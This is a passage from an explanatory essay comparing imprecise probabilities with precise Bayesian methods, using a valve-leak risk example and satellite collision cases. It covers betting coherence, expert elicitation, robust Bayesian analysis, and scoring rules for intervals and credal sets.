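The theorem does not apply directly to Tom's 1 in 7,800, because he has no data that could vary from sample to sample. But his log-uniform calculation produces overconfidence in much the same way, by turning ignorance about ten factors into near certainty about their product.

### What imprecise methods offer instead

Martin's 2025 review describes a method that avoids the problem by taking a maximum instead of a sum. It first assigns each possible value of the unknown a plausibility, which is the proportion of samples that would fit the value at least as badly as the actual data do, if that value were true. The upper probability of a statement is the plausibility of the most plausible value that would make it true, so many implausible values can't add up to a plausible statement. The lower probability is 1 minus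 the upper probability of the statement's negation.

When the satellites appear to be heading for a direct hit, this method puts the probability of collision between 86% and 100% if the tracking error is 5 metres, and between 0.005% and 100% if it is a kilometre. The lower limit is the figure that the standard calculation gives. The upper limit stays at 100% because the best estimate is still a collision. Good data can also lower the upper limit. If the best estimate puts the satellites 5 kilometres apart, with an error of 1 kilometre, the upper limit is about 1 in 250,000.

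Martin proves that, if the statistical model of the data is correct, the method gives a false statement a lower probability above 95% in at most 5% of samples. A corresponding limit holds for any other level. He admits that this reliability is "incredibly easy to achieve", since a method that always gives the answer "between 0 and 1" has it too. As the kilometre example shows, an honest answer can still be far from useful, so a good method must also get as much as possible out of the data.

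Imprecise methods may not be the only way to avoid false confidence. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) argues that imprecision is unavoidable for anyone who wants guarantees about every possible statement, but an analyst may need them for only one kind of statement. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) studied satellites that would just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. They simulated 100,000 measurements at each level of noise, and the Bayesian probability of a miss rose as the noise increased. They also built a confidence distribution, a curve based on how the measured distance varies between samples. It wrongly gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of samples. For one measured distance of 5, with an error of 2.5, it gave a collision 22% confidence, while the Bayesian probability was just under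 5%. *Space Oddity?* also finds that the usual estimate of collision probability can be badly biased, although highly accurate inference about the distance is possible.

A single curve can therefore be reliable if the analyst builds it for one question. Cunen and colleagues could not get their curve by combining those for the two coordinates of the satellites' position, and they would have needed a new curve for a different question. An ordinary probability distribution gives a precise answer to every question asked of it. In *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2023), Martin remarks that this requires an enormous amount of information, more than a model and some data can reliably supply.

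### The Bayesian answers

Several readers of the LessWrong post saw nothing wrong with the low collision probability. Collisions are rare, and someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely. Suppose the true distances between many pairs of satellites are spread evenly over a very wide area. Then only about 1 in 20,000 of the pairs that a tracker with a one-kilometre error measures as a direct hit will collide, so the Bayesian figure is exactly right.

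This tracker will also never trigger an alarm for a pair that is about to collide. The two facts are compatible because the Bayesian asks how often a collision follows a given measurement, while the theorem concerns how often a given true state produces misleading measurements. An operator deciding about one pair needs the Bayesian figure, provided the prior is right. Someone choosing a warning system also needs to know how many collisions it would miss.

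Liu and colleagues explain that Bayesian conclusions are reliable in the long run if the analyst's prior matches the process that produces the unknown values. Critics of precise probability accept this. According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real, but no guarantee against it if they are artificial. Liu and colleagues add that analysts rarely know the true process. They recommend adjusting Bayesian intervals until they are reliable whatever that process is.

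Some Bayesians share the worry about default priors. In the blog post *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman complains that probabilities derived from such priors tend to be too strong. They are valid if one accepts the assumed prior, but they typically make no sense as unconditional statements. A Bayesian can respond by putting real knowledge into the prior. Satellite operators can do this because they have records of many close approaches, but it is harder at the plant, where nobody has a collection of similar valves to learn from.

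Hejduk and colleagues at NASA agree that a low collision probability based on poor tracking does not show that a satellite is safe. For practical reasons, they still recommend treating it like any other low probability. They think operators need evidence to justify a manoeuvre, and poor data cannot provide it. Moving a satellite has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's work. Operators also already accept the risk from the roughly 95% of dangerous debris that is too small to track.

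Hejduk and colleagues also measured how often more cautious rules would require action, using about 11,000 close approaches by twelve NASA spacecraft. One day beforehand, the usual threshold triggered action in 33 cases, while a rule based on confidence regions, similar to one that Balch had proposed, triggered it in 335. Three days beforehand, the usual threshold triggered action in 59 cases and the confidence-region rule in 378. They concluded that operators could not sustain the higher rate. Their result does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that protecting against false confidence in safety can require six to ten times as many manoeuvres, most of them unnecessary.

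### The endpoints are guesses too

Tom can also use the argument about honesty against Ines. She refuses to guess the shape of a distribution but accepts guesses for the two ends of each input's range. Her range for the valve includes a probability of 0.1 and excludes 0.11, and nothing in the plant's records supports a limit at exactly that point.

This is a serious objection, because experts' ranges are often too narrow. When people give ranges they are 90% sure of, they are usually wrong much more than 10% of the time. Even if each of the engineers' three ranges had a 90% chance of containing the true value, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only 73% of the time. At 80% each, the figure falls to 51%. Ines's guarantee holds only when all three ranges are right. Her result may still be right by luck when they aren't, since a low factor can offset one that is too high.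 But if all three probabilities were 0.2, a leak would have a probability of 0.008, eight times her upper limit.

Tom could use distributions without hard limits, for example by giving a 5% probability to values above 0.1. He would then regard a high value as unlikely but not impossible. An interval can't express this, but a p-box can. Ines could say there is at least a 95% chance that the value is below 0.1, and leave the rest of the distribution open.

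Ferson and colleagues instead recommend giving uncertain endpoints as intervals themselves. If the engineers think the upper limit for each step is between 0.1 and 0.3, Ines should calculate with 0.3. Her upper limit for the leak then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 37. But 0.3 is also a guess, and the only upper limit on a probability that needs no judgement is 1. If she keeps widening her ranges to be safe, she will end up with vacuous bounds.

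Measurements can replace some of the guessing, but small samples don't narrow the bounds much. Ferson and colleagues give an example with six measurements of a quantity between 0 and 1: 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. For a sample of six, standard 95% confidence limits extend about 52 percentage points on either side of the observed share of values below any given point. Half the measurements are below 0.65, so within these limits the true share below 0.65 could be anything from 0 to 100%.

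The objection about endpoints does not favour the distributions Tom has used. His uniform and log-uniform distributions take the engineers' limits as given and then add a shape. If a limit is wrong, both he and Ines are wrong, but he can be misled even when the limits are right. For example, a true leak probability of 1 in 5,000 is within Ines's range but four times above the top of the log-uniform 90% range. A distribution with tails avoids the hard limits, but Tom would then have to explain why he gives values above 0.1 a probability of 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

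Ines can answer most of the objection by stating her result conditionally: if each of the three probabilities is within the engineers' limits, the probability of a leak is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000. That statement is true even if the engineers are wrong. Tom can do the same, but he has to add a distribution for each step and an assumption about how the three are related.

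## The case for stating a single distribution

Precise Bayesians can admit that Tom's distribution goes beyond the engineers' limits, but they argue that a rational person has to do so. Their oldest argument for this is about betting.

### Betting and sure loss

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, describes an urn of 30 red and 70 yellow marbles. A reasonable person would pay up to 0.70 for a bet that returns 1 if the next marble is yellow. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they consider fair for such a bet on it. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (2012) sets out one reading of a fair price, in which the person would buy the bet at any lower price and sell it at any higher one.

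De Finetti showed that a person's fair prices for bets must obey the rules of probability. If they don't, an opponent can choose a combination of bets that makes the person lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call this a sure loss, or a Dutch book.

Suppose Ines is wary of Ellsberg's urn of red, blue and yellow marbles. She calls 0.30 a fair price for a bet on blue, and the same for a bet on yellow. She also calls 0.67 fair for a bet on "blue or yellow", because she knows two-thirds of the marbles are one or the other. An opponent buys the first two bets from her for 0.60 together and sells her the third for 0.67. If the marble is red, no bet pays. If it is blue or yellow, she collects 1 on the third bet and pays out 1 on one of the others. Either way she loses 0.07. She can avoid this only if her price for "blue or yellow" equals the sum of her prices for blue and for yellow, which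 is the addition rule of probability.

Walley replies that Ines lost money because she would take either side of each bet at the same price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Walley built his theory on Smith's insight. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) likewise criticizes de Finetti for presupposing that people can choose between buying and selling at almost any price, whatever they believe.

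Suppose Ines has two prices. She will pay at most 0.20 for a bet on blue and will not sell one for less than 0.47, and she treats yellow the same way. Her price for "blue or yellow" is still 0.67, whether she buys or sells. An opponent who tries the same scheme must pay her 0.94 for the bets on blue and yellow and gets only 0.67 for selling her the bet on "blue or yellow", so he is sure to lose 0.27. If he reverses the scheme, he sells her the bets on blue and yellow for 0.40 and buys the bet on "blue or yellow" for 0.67, and again loses 0.27.

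Having two prices does not automatically protect Ines. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) points out that someone whose buying price is above their selling price also faces a sure loss. If she would buy a bet for 0.50 and sell it for 0.40, an opponent can sell it to her and buy it straight back, leaving her 0.10 worse off.

Walley also requires coherence, a stricter condition that *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) explains. Suppose Ines would pay 0.30 for blue and 0.30 for yellow but only 0.50 for "blue or yellow". Nobody can exploit these prices, but buying the first two bets amounts to buying the third for 0.60, so her price of 0.50 is too low. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* states the lower envelope theorem, by which buying prices are coherent exactly when some credal set (a set of probability distributions) produces them. Each price is the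 lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives the bet. De Finetti's fair prices are the special case in which the set has one member.

The betting argument therefore shows that a person with a single price for each bet must use probabilities, but not that everyone must have a single price. A precise Bayesian can answer that people facing real decisions cannot decline to choose. If no one decides whether to add a second alarm, the plant will not have one next year. de Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Probability Trees*, acknowledge that a Bayesian always has a best option, while imprecise models allow for indecision. They think indecision is often more realistic. But the philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out that someone with two prices may turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit.

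If Ines were forced to take one side of every bet at every price, the prices at which she switched from buying to selling would have to behave like probabilities. But coherence would not determine which probabilities she should use. Tom's three distributions gave leak probabilities more than a thousandfold apart, and all three are coherent, meaning that an opponent could not guarantee a profit against any of them.

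*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) goes further and argues that imprecise beliefs are better at avoiding both sure loss and dependence on how a problem is presented. One of its test cases is Bas van Fraassen's box factory, a puzzle about cubes in which the answer depends on whether we assume that all lengths or all volumes are equally likely, just as Tom's answer depended on his choice of scale.

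### Does the imprecision belong to the expert or to the interview?

O'Hagan and Oakley accept that experts' statements are imprecise, but they do not think this requires anything other than probability. Before the Albuquerque workshop, O'Hagan wrote that he did not believe anyone could know only that a quantity lies in an interval, and he called problems based on that assumption "non-problems".

The workshop's organisers disagreed. Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues give four kinds of counterexample in *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*. Physical limits may be all that is known about a quantity nobody has studied. A component that passes one inspection and fails the next broke at some unknown time in between. A digital reading of 12.64 means a value between 12.635 and 12.645. And a laboratory sometimes finds only that a chemical's concentration is below the lowest level it can detect.

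O'Hagan has a fair answer to some of these. An engineer who knows that the component wears out will think it more likely to have failed late in the period than early. A chemist who has measured the same substance elsewhere will have some idea how far below the detection limit its concentration usually lies. But people can know more than an interval without knowing a distribution. The chemist may be sure that low concentrations are more likely than high ones but have no grounds for saying how much more likely.

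As Oakley and O'Hagan concede, an expert's few statements do not identify one distribution, and the distributions that fit them can differ greatly. Suppose a flood expert says that a river's next yearly peak is equally likely to be above or below its usual level, and has a 50% chance of being within one metre of that level. If the analyst fits a bell curve to these statements, the chance that the peak will be more than five metres above the usual level is about 1 in 2,700. If the analyst fits a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the chance is about 1 in 16. If the expert also thinks the peak is as likely to be more than a metre above the usual level as more than a metre below it, the statements alone allow any chance from 0 to 1 in 4.

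Oakley and O'Hagan deal with this gap by using more probability. They treat the expert's curve as unknown to the analyst, who starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves that favours smooth ones. Each of the expert's statements then makes some curves more likely and others less likely. The remaining spread among the curves shows how much the statements leave open, and averaging over the curves gives a single distribution for the river. The paper also considers imprecise statements, such as "about 50%". Daneshkhah, who adapted the method, says that this imprecision adds to the analyst's uncertainty but does not affect the expert's true curve.

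This assumes that the expert has a true curve. If Levi is right that a person can judge the evidence too weak for one, the analyst is estimating something that does not exist. Even if the curve exists, the method must fill in what the expert did not say. At five metres above the usual level, the result depends heavily on which tails the analyst considered likely at the start. More questions would help, but no finite number of answers determines the whole curve.

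Some evidence suggests that experts can at least supply distributions. *The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004) draws on more than 10,000 judgements from 29 panels, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanic eruptions. Cooke found that experts had no trouble expressing their beliefs as quantiles of a distribution, and he suspects that reports to the contrary reflect the analyst's attitude. But he also says that experts cooperate and try to answer in whatever form the analyst suggests. The same people might therefore have given intervals just as readily if asked.

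Ferson and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an engineer says "I don't know" and the analyst insists that the engineer knows more. They agree that pressing an engineer can bring out useful knowledge, but they ask whether an analyst should ever believe an engineer who claims not to know. An analyst whose method always ends with a full distribution cannot accept that answer.

### What a stated number means

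Cooke's main argument is that a mathematical term needs an operational definition, a rule that connects it with something people can do or observe. At a meeting in 1996 he asked Didier Dubois, a leading advocate of possibility theory, how many legs a squizzel has. Dubois replied that Cooke would first have to tell him what a squizzel was. Cooke says he feels the same way when someone asks him for "the degree of possibility that the Loch Ness monster exists".

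For degrees of belief, he prefers the statistician Leonard Savage's definition. John may choose one of two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same amounts depending on whether the United States wins. If John takes the first ticket, his degree of belief in a French win is at least as high as his degree of belief in an American one. Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability distribution represents all such comparisons. One axiom is that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers the French ticket to the American one, and the American one to a Belgian one, also prefers the French one to the Belgian one.

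Cooke complains that advocates of possibility and fuzzy membership rarely offer anything similar, and that the formal rules of these theories can give absurd results. In some of these theories, the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the degrees of A and B. Cooke imagines an email from a stranger called Quincy, who seems as likely to be a man as a woman. "Quincy is a man" and "Quincy is a woman" each get a degree of 1/2, so the rule also gives 1/2 to "Quincy is both a man and a woman".

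Cooke acknowledges that Dubois and colleagues later gave possibility theory a foundation in choices, but he finds the result strange. Roughly, the theory ranks actions by their best or worst consequence. By his account, it implies that someone who would rather have $100 than toss a coin to win or lose $1 million should also prefer $100 to a coin toss that pays either $1 million or $99.

Lower and upper probabilities do much better on Cooke's test. Every distribution in a credal set assigns zero probability to Quincy being both a man and a woman, so the upper probability is also zero. For a fair coin, every distribution assigns heads a probability of 1/2, and no one has to refuse the second toss. Walley also defines the two probabilities in terms of behaviour, as a person's buying and selling prices.

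Savage's tickets work less well. If every distribution in John's credal set makes France more likely to win than the United States, he will take the French ticket. If the distributions disagree, he has no settled preference, but he still has to take a ticket when made to choose, and an observer can't tell from his choice that he was undecided. To test for indecision, the observer can add a dollar to one of the prizes. The extra dollar should settle John's choice if he thinks the two teams equally likely to win, but it may make no difference if he is undecided.

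The prices may also be unstable. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, points out that someone who puts a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 would presumably put it between 0.55 and 0.85 with more confidence, and might put it between 0.65 and 0.75 with less. He therefore gives each bound a confidence weight, defined by how much the person would stake at that price. This gives the bounds a clear meaning, but a person no longer has just one lower probability. Analysts also have less practice at obtaining bounds from people, and Smithson, in *Elicitation*, calls the subject relatively unexplored.

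A definition based on choices shows what someone believes but not whether the belief is any good. Cooke therefore scores his experts on questions whose answers can be checked, and he calls it foolhardy to use subjective probabilities without such a check. Neither Tom nor Ines has passed such a check, and nobody will watch the plant long enough to count leaks that happen once in 7,800 years, let alone once in a billion. Tom can at least say which bets he would accept. Ines can too, but only if she says her range describes her own betting prices. If she publishes the range without saying whether it limits a frequency or describes a belief, Cooke's complaint applies to her.

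### Probabilities of probabilities

Tom might give the same figure whether he had watched a thousand valves or none. Ines may object that a single number doesn't show this difference in evidence, but precise Bayesians reply that he can show it by putting a probability distribution on the unknown probability.

Suppose Tom thinks there is a 10% chance that the plant's valve came from a bad batch. A bad valve sticks with a probability of 0.1 in any year, and a good one with a probability of 0.001. If it sticks, the damage costs $10 million. His expected loss for the coming year is

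0.1 × (0.1 × $10 million) + 0.9 × (0.001 × $10 million) = $109,000.

This equals 0.0109 × $10 million, where 0.0109 is the average of the two probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Tom's expected loss would be the same if he were certain that the probability was 0.0109. A backup valve that costs $100,000 a year and prevents all the damage is therefore worth buying in both cases. When a single decision has fixed stakes and no chance to learn more, the best choice depends only on the average probability.

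*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) makes this argument using failures of nuclear power plants, and stresses that the right figure is the mean, not the median. The median here is 0.001, which would give an expected loss of only $10,000 and wrongly suggest that the backup was a waste of money. *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory* (Baron, 2017) similarly argues that the distinction between ambiguity and ordinary risk is a matter of perception, and that the theory does not need it. On this view, someone with symmetrical opinions about blue and yellow should value a single bet on blue in Ellsberg's urn as much as a bet on red.

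The spread matters again when Tom can learn something. If the valve sticks in the first year and the staff free it without replacing it, the chance that it came from the bad batch rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.1) / 0.0109 = 92%.

His probability that it will stick the following year rises from 1.1% to 9.2%. If he had been certain of 0.0109 from the start, his probability would have stayed at 1.1%. Howard makes the same point about nuclear plants, where one plant's failure can greatly increase the probability that an analyst must assign to another's.

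The spread also determines what an inspection is worth. If an inspector could tell Tom which batch the valve came from, Tom would buy the backup only for a bad valve. His expected cost would fall from $100,000 to $19,000, so he should be willing to pay up to $81,000 for the inspection. If he already knew the probability was 0.0109, the inspection would be worth nothing.

Repeated exposure has a similar effect. Suppose a hundred plants use valves from the same batch, and nobody knows whether it is the bad one. The expected number of stuck valves in a year is 1.09, the same as if each valve were known to stick with a probability of 0.0109. But the chance that at least five stick in the same year is 9.8%, compared with 0.5% if the probability were known. A single plant deciding for one year doesn't need to know about the spread, but an insurer who covers all hundred plants does.

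Cooke gives a real example, a study of nitrogen oxide emissions from about two million Dutch petrol cars without a regulated catalytic converter. In the study's uncertainty model, the correlation between the emissions of two randomly chosen cars was 0.04. Between two groups of 100 cars it was 0.57, and between two groups of 10,000 it was 0.99. The correlation rises with group size because differences between individual cars average out, leaving the errors that affect all the cars.

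In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl argues that ordinary probability models can already express the difference between a probability someone is sure of and one they are unsure of. Tom's model does this by including the batch as an unknown.

The usual objection is that this leads to a regress. Tom said there was a 10% chance of a bad batch, but he may be no surer of that figure than of the chance that the valve will stick. If he thinks 5% and 20% are equally likely, he can average again, and his probability that the valve will stick becomes 1.3%. Then someone can ask why he thinks they are equally likely.

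Mathematically, the regress is harmless because each extra level averages out. *Higher Order Probabilities* shows that a single joint distribution can always replace such a hierarchy. But the answer still depends on the numbers at the top level, and each new level requires judgements that are further from anything the engineers have seen. I. J. Good recommended higher-order probabilities anyway. Nau considers them useful as a concept but hard to put into practice, and thinks they lack a convincing theoretical basis. The regress is also a problem for bounds, since their endpoints are uncertain. Nau answers that moving from single probabilities to intervals, and from intervals to weighted intervals, makes it possible to describe new kinds of behaviour, whereas it is not obvious what a further level would add.

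### Robust Bayesian analysis

A Bayesian can also stop the regress by not averaging. In robust Bayesian analysis, also called Bayesian sensitivity analysis, the analyst specifies a set of prior distributions that all fit the available knowledge, updates each one on the same data, and reports the smallest and largest resulting probabilities. These are lower and upper probabilities, so Bayesian calculations can produce the same kind of range that Ines reports.

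*Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions* (Picard and Vander Wiel, 2017) applies the method to detonators at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists had dropped a 2.5-kilogram anvil on 25 of them from heights between 45 and 90 centimetres. The analysts wanted the probability that this type of detonator was safe, defined as going off less than once in a million drops from 5 centimetres. No test had come near that height, so the answer had to rely on a model and prior opinion. With a single prior built from one scientist's estimates, the probability was 0.452161, which Picard and Vander Wiel printed to six decimals to show how misleading such precision is.

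They argue that putting a further distribution on the scientist's estimates would not have solved this, because the resulting prior would be wider but still exact. Instead they accepted a range of priors. The original prior gave a 16% probability that the height at which half the detonators go off was below 58 centimetres. They also accepted priors that gave this a probability from 5% to 25%, and set similar limits for the other judgements. They admit that the edges of such a set are artificial, since a prior that gives 24.9% is in the set and one that gives 25.1% is not, although nobody could tell the two apart.

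According to Picard and Vander Wiel, robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability differ little in most applications but rest on different philosophies. In a simplified version of the robust Bayesian view, one correct prior exists but is unknown, whereas defenders of imprecise probability believe there is only a correct set of priors.

The plant's valve shows where this difference matters. If the engineers will say only that the chance of a bad batch is between 5% and 20%, the probability that the valve sticks next year is between 0.6% and 2.1%. If it sticks once, the range for the following year becomes 8.4% to 9.6%. The backup valve is worth buying whenever the probability is above 1%, so after one failure it is worth buying under every prior in the set, but before any failure it is worth buying under only some of them. Before a failure, a robust Bayesian would therefore question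 the engineers further about the batch, while Ines might accept 0.6% to 2.1% as the complete answer.

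## What makes a bound uninformative

People use "uninformative" for four different shortcomings, and a range can have one without the others. For example, the valve's range of 0.6% to 2.1% is narrow, but a critic might still call it uninformative because it does not settle whether to buy the backup.

A range is vacuous if it excludes nothing. It is wide in absolute terms if the difference between its ends is large, and wide in orders of magnitude if the upper end is many times the lower. It is inconclusive on a question if some values in the range imply one answer and others imply a different one. The same range can therefore be inconclusive on one reader's question but settle another's.

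| Range of probabilities | Width | Upper end divided by lower end | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 1 in 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | no limit | silent | silent |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | yes | yes |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 1 million | silent | no |
| 0.00009 to 0.00011 | 0.00002 | 1.2 | silent | no |

Ines's range for the leak, in the third row, spans six orders of magnitude but is enough to answer one of the two questions, because it excludes every probability above 1 in 1,000. The range in the last row is fifty times narrower but can't be used to answer any more of them than hers. The range from 0.2 to 0.7 is much wider than either in absolute terms, but it is enough to answer both questions.

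Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on what the reader wants to know. If a leak costs $10 million, Ines's range puts the expected loss between 1 cent and $10,000 a year, and a large company may regard all of these amounts as small. The ratio matters for ranking the leak against a fire whose yearly probability is 1 in a million, because the leak could be a thousand times more likely than the fire or a thousand times less likely. But ratios can mislead when the lower end is zero, because a range from 0 to 1 in a million spans infinitely many orders of magnitude even though most people would find it reassuring.

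People often think in ratios when they are unsure how large a quantity is. The blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) uses the example of guessing an American footballer's career passing yards. The writer starts with a range of 20,000 to 100,000 and finds its middle on a log scale, about 45,000. The writer then multiplies and divides that middle by the same factor to get a wider range of 13,000 to 150,000. In yards, the upper end of the wider range is more than three times as far from the middle as the lower end.

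Two plants' ranges can also overlap even when the risk model shows that one plant is safer. Suppose a second plant is identical except for an extra alarm, which fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 when everything else has failed. The probability of a leak there is between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴. This overlaps with the first plant's range, so the two ranges alone do not show which plant is safer. But whatever the shared probabilities are, the extra alarm makes a leak at least ten times less likely at the second plant.

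### Why containing the truth is not enough

A range from 0 to 1 always contains the true value, so reliability alone doesn't make a method good. The method also has to be efficient, giving ranges no wider than necessary. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (Martin, 2022) shows that a method that is reliable without any prior information remains reliable when some is available, so the reason to use that information is to gain efficiency. In the paper's running example, however, several ways of using it were less efficient than ignoring it.

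The interval score combines both requirements in one number. Suppose a forecaster gives a range from l to u that is meant to contain an unknown quantity with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% range. Once the true value is known, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true value falls outside the range),

and a lower score is better. If the range contains the true value, the distance is zero and only the width counts.

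The factor 2/α gives a forecaster with a precise distribution a reason to be honest. Raising u by a small amount d adds d to the width but reduces the penalty by 2d/α whenever the true value is higher still. This improves the average score only while the chance of a value above u is more than α/2. The same reasoning applies to l, so a forecaster giving a 90% range gets the best average score by leaving a 5% chance on each side.

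A narrow range that misses the true value can score better than a wide one that contains it. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, use the example of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, which was 159, and the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". If both are 90% ranges, each one's score is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses, and lower is better. The narrow range misses by 9 and scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, which is better than the wide range's 250. If both are 95% ranges, the penalty for missing doubles, so the narrow range scores 370 and the wide one is better. The ranking changes at a confidence level of about 92.5%.

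The interval score penalizes width according to the stated confidence, but users may have their own tolerance for imprecision. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose a way to measure that tolerance for programs that can answer with several labels, such as "shirt or coat" for a picture of clothing. A single correct label earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns nothing. A pair that includes the correct label earns (θ + 1)/4, where θ is between 1 and 3 and is higher for users who tolerate more imprecision.

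With θ at 1.4, a correct pair earns 0.6. If the pair is certain to include the right label, the user should prefer it whenever the best single label has less than a 60% chance of being right. The procedure for finding a user's θ would be to show them a few examples classified by a precise program and a more cautious one, and ask which program did better. Each answer roughly halves the possible range of θ. In simulations on six datasets, each step needed between 4 and 12 examples, but nobody has yet tried the procedure on real users.

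Comparing Ines and Tom on the interval score would require knowing the true probability of a leak. Suppose both gave 90% ranges, with Tom's log-uniform range running from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If we measure width and distance in orders of magnitude, Ines scores 6 whenever her range contains the true probability. Tom scores 3.4 if his range contains it, but 15.4 if the true probability is 1 in 5,000. Nobody could work out either score in practice. Someone watching the plant for a year would learn only whether a leak happened, not how probable it was, so a forecast of a single event has to be scored against the event itself.

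### Scoring a range of probabilities

For single probabilities, the problem of rewarding honest reports is solved. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. His rule gives a forecaster who states a probability q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and a higher one for saying anything else, such as 0.25 for saying 50%. A score is called strictly proper if, like Brier's, it always gives the honest report a lower expected penalty than any other report.

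Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that nothing similar exists for ranges. No score for forecasts of lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper if it is both real-valued (a single number) and continuous (a tiny change in the forecast cannot make the score jump).

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result for credal sets. They require an honest report to do at least as well as any other according to every distribution in the forecaster's set. This requirement cannot work. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather has a set that includes both certain rain and certain dryness. For "0 to 1" to be this person's best report according to both, it must score at least as well as every other report whether it rains or stays dry. But then a forecaster who believes the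 chance of rain is exactly 30% can also report "0 to 1" and lose nothing. Singh and colleagues show that any score that meets the requirement must give every report the same score.

An employer therefore can't write a single scoring rule of this kind that gives every forecaster a reason to report exactly the range they believe. Depending on the rule, some will do as well or better by widening their ranges, and others by claiming precision they don't have. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward honest imprecision, but it doesn't show that imprecise beliefs are irrational.

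The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that accuracy determines whether beliefs are rational, and also that beliefs should be represented by sets of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that these views are incompatible. Ines can avoid the conflict by following Levi, who justified imprecise beliefs by the weakness of the evidence rather than by their accuracy.

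Betting prices do not reliably reveal an honest range either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, imagine a bookmaker who must quote a buying price and a selling price for a bet to a customer who already knows the outcome. The bookmaker risks a loss by buying at any price above 0 or selling at any price below 1, so the safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, whatever the bookmaker believes. Observers who took these prices for the bookmaker's probabilities would wrongly infer complete ignorance, when the bookmaker was only guarding against a better-informed customer.

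Their own method, from 2025, scores single probabilities rather than ranges. It uses an ordinary strictly proper rule, such as Brier's, and identifies which forecasts the person considers acceptable. If "acceptable" means best according to at least one distribution in the person's credal set, the acceptable forecasts match the set exactly. If it means that no other forecast is better according to every distribution, the method fills in any gaps in the set.

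The worst-case expectation rule, which picks the forecast whose worst expected score over the set is best, reveals much less about the forecaster's range. Under Brier's score, a forecast of 1/2 receives a penalty of exactly 1/4 whatever happens, so anyone whose range includes 1/2 will say 1/2. Someone with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 gives the same answer as someone with a range of 0.49 to 0.51. Ines's range for the leak lies entirely below 1/2, so she would give its upper end, 1 in 1,000. Under a different strictly proper score in the paper, the forecast that receives the same penalty whatever happens is about 0.577.

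The method can recover a whole credal set from someone who cooperates. But the score applies to one forecast at a time, so it gives the person no incentive to list all and only the acceptable forecasts.

Singh and colleagues instead involve the person who will use the forecast. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the user gains from a decision. The user decides by combining the distributions in the reported set, for example by averaging them. If the forecaster knows the weights in advance, reporting only the weighted average leads to the same decision and the same payment, so an honest report is not the only optimal one. The user therefore announces only how likely each weighting is, and chooses one at random after receiving the report. Any part of the set might then affect the payment, and they prove that this randomised score is strictly proper.

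The scheme works only if the decision reflects fine differences in belief. The plant's managers can only choose whether to buy the second alarm, so every range that lies entirely above their threshold would lead to the same purchase and the same payment. The forecaster must also accept the announced chances of each weighting. A precise Bayesian could point out that the method works by supplying a precise distribution that the forecaster's own beliefs lack.

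### How people respond to wide ranges

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) report three studies in which they asked people to rank estimates by preference. For one question, about the United Nations, they told respondents that the correct answer was 159 and asked whether "140 to 150" or "50 to 300" was the better estimate. About 90% chose "140 to 150", although they knew it was wrong.

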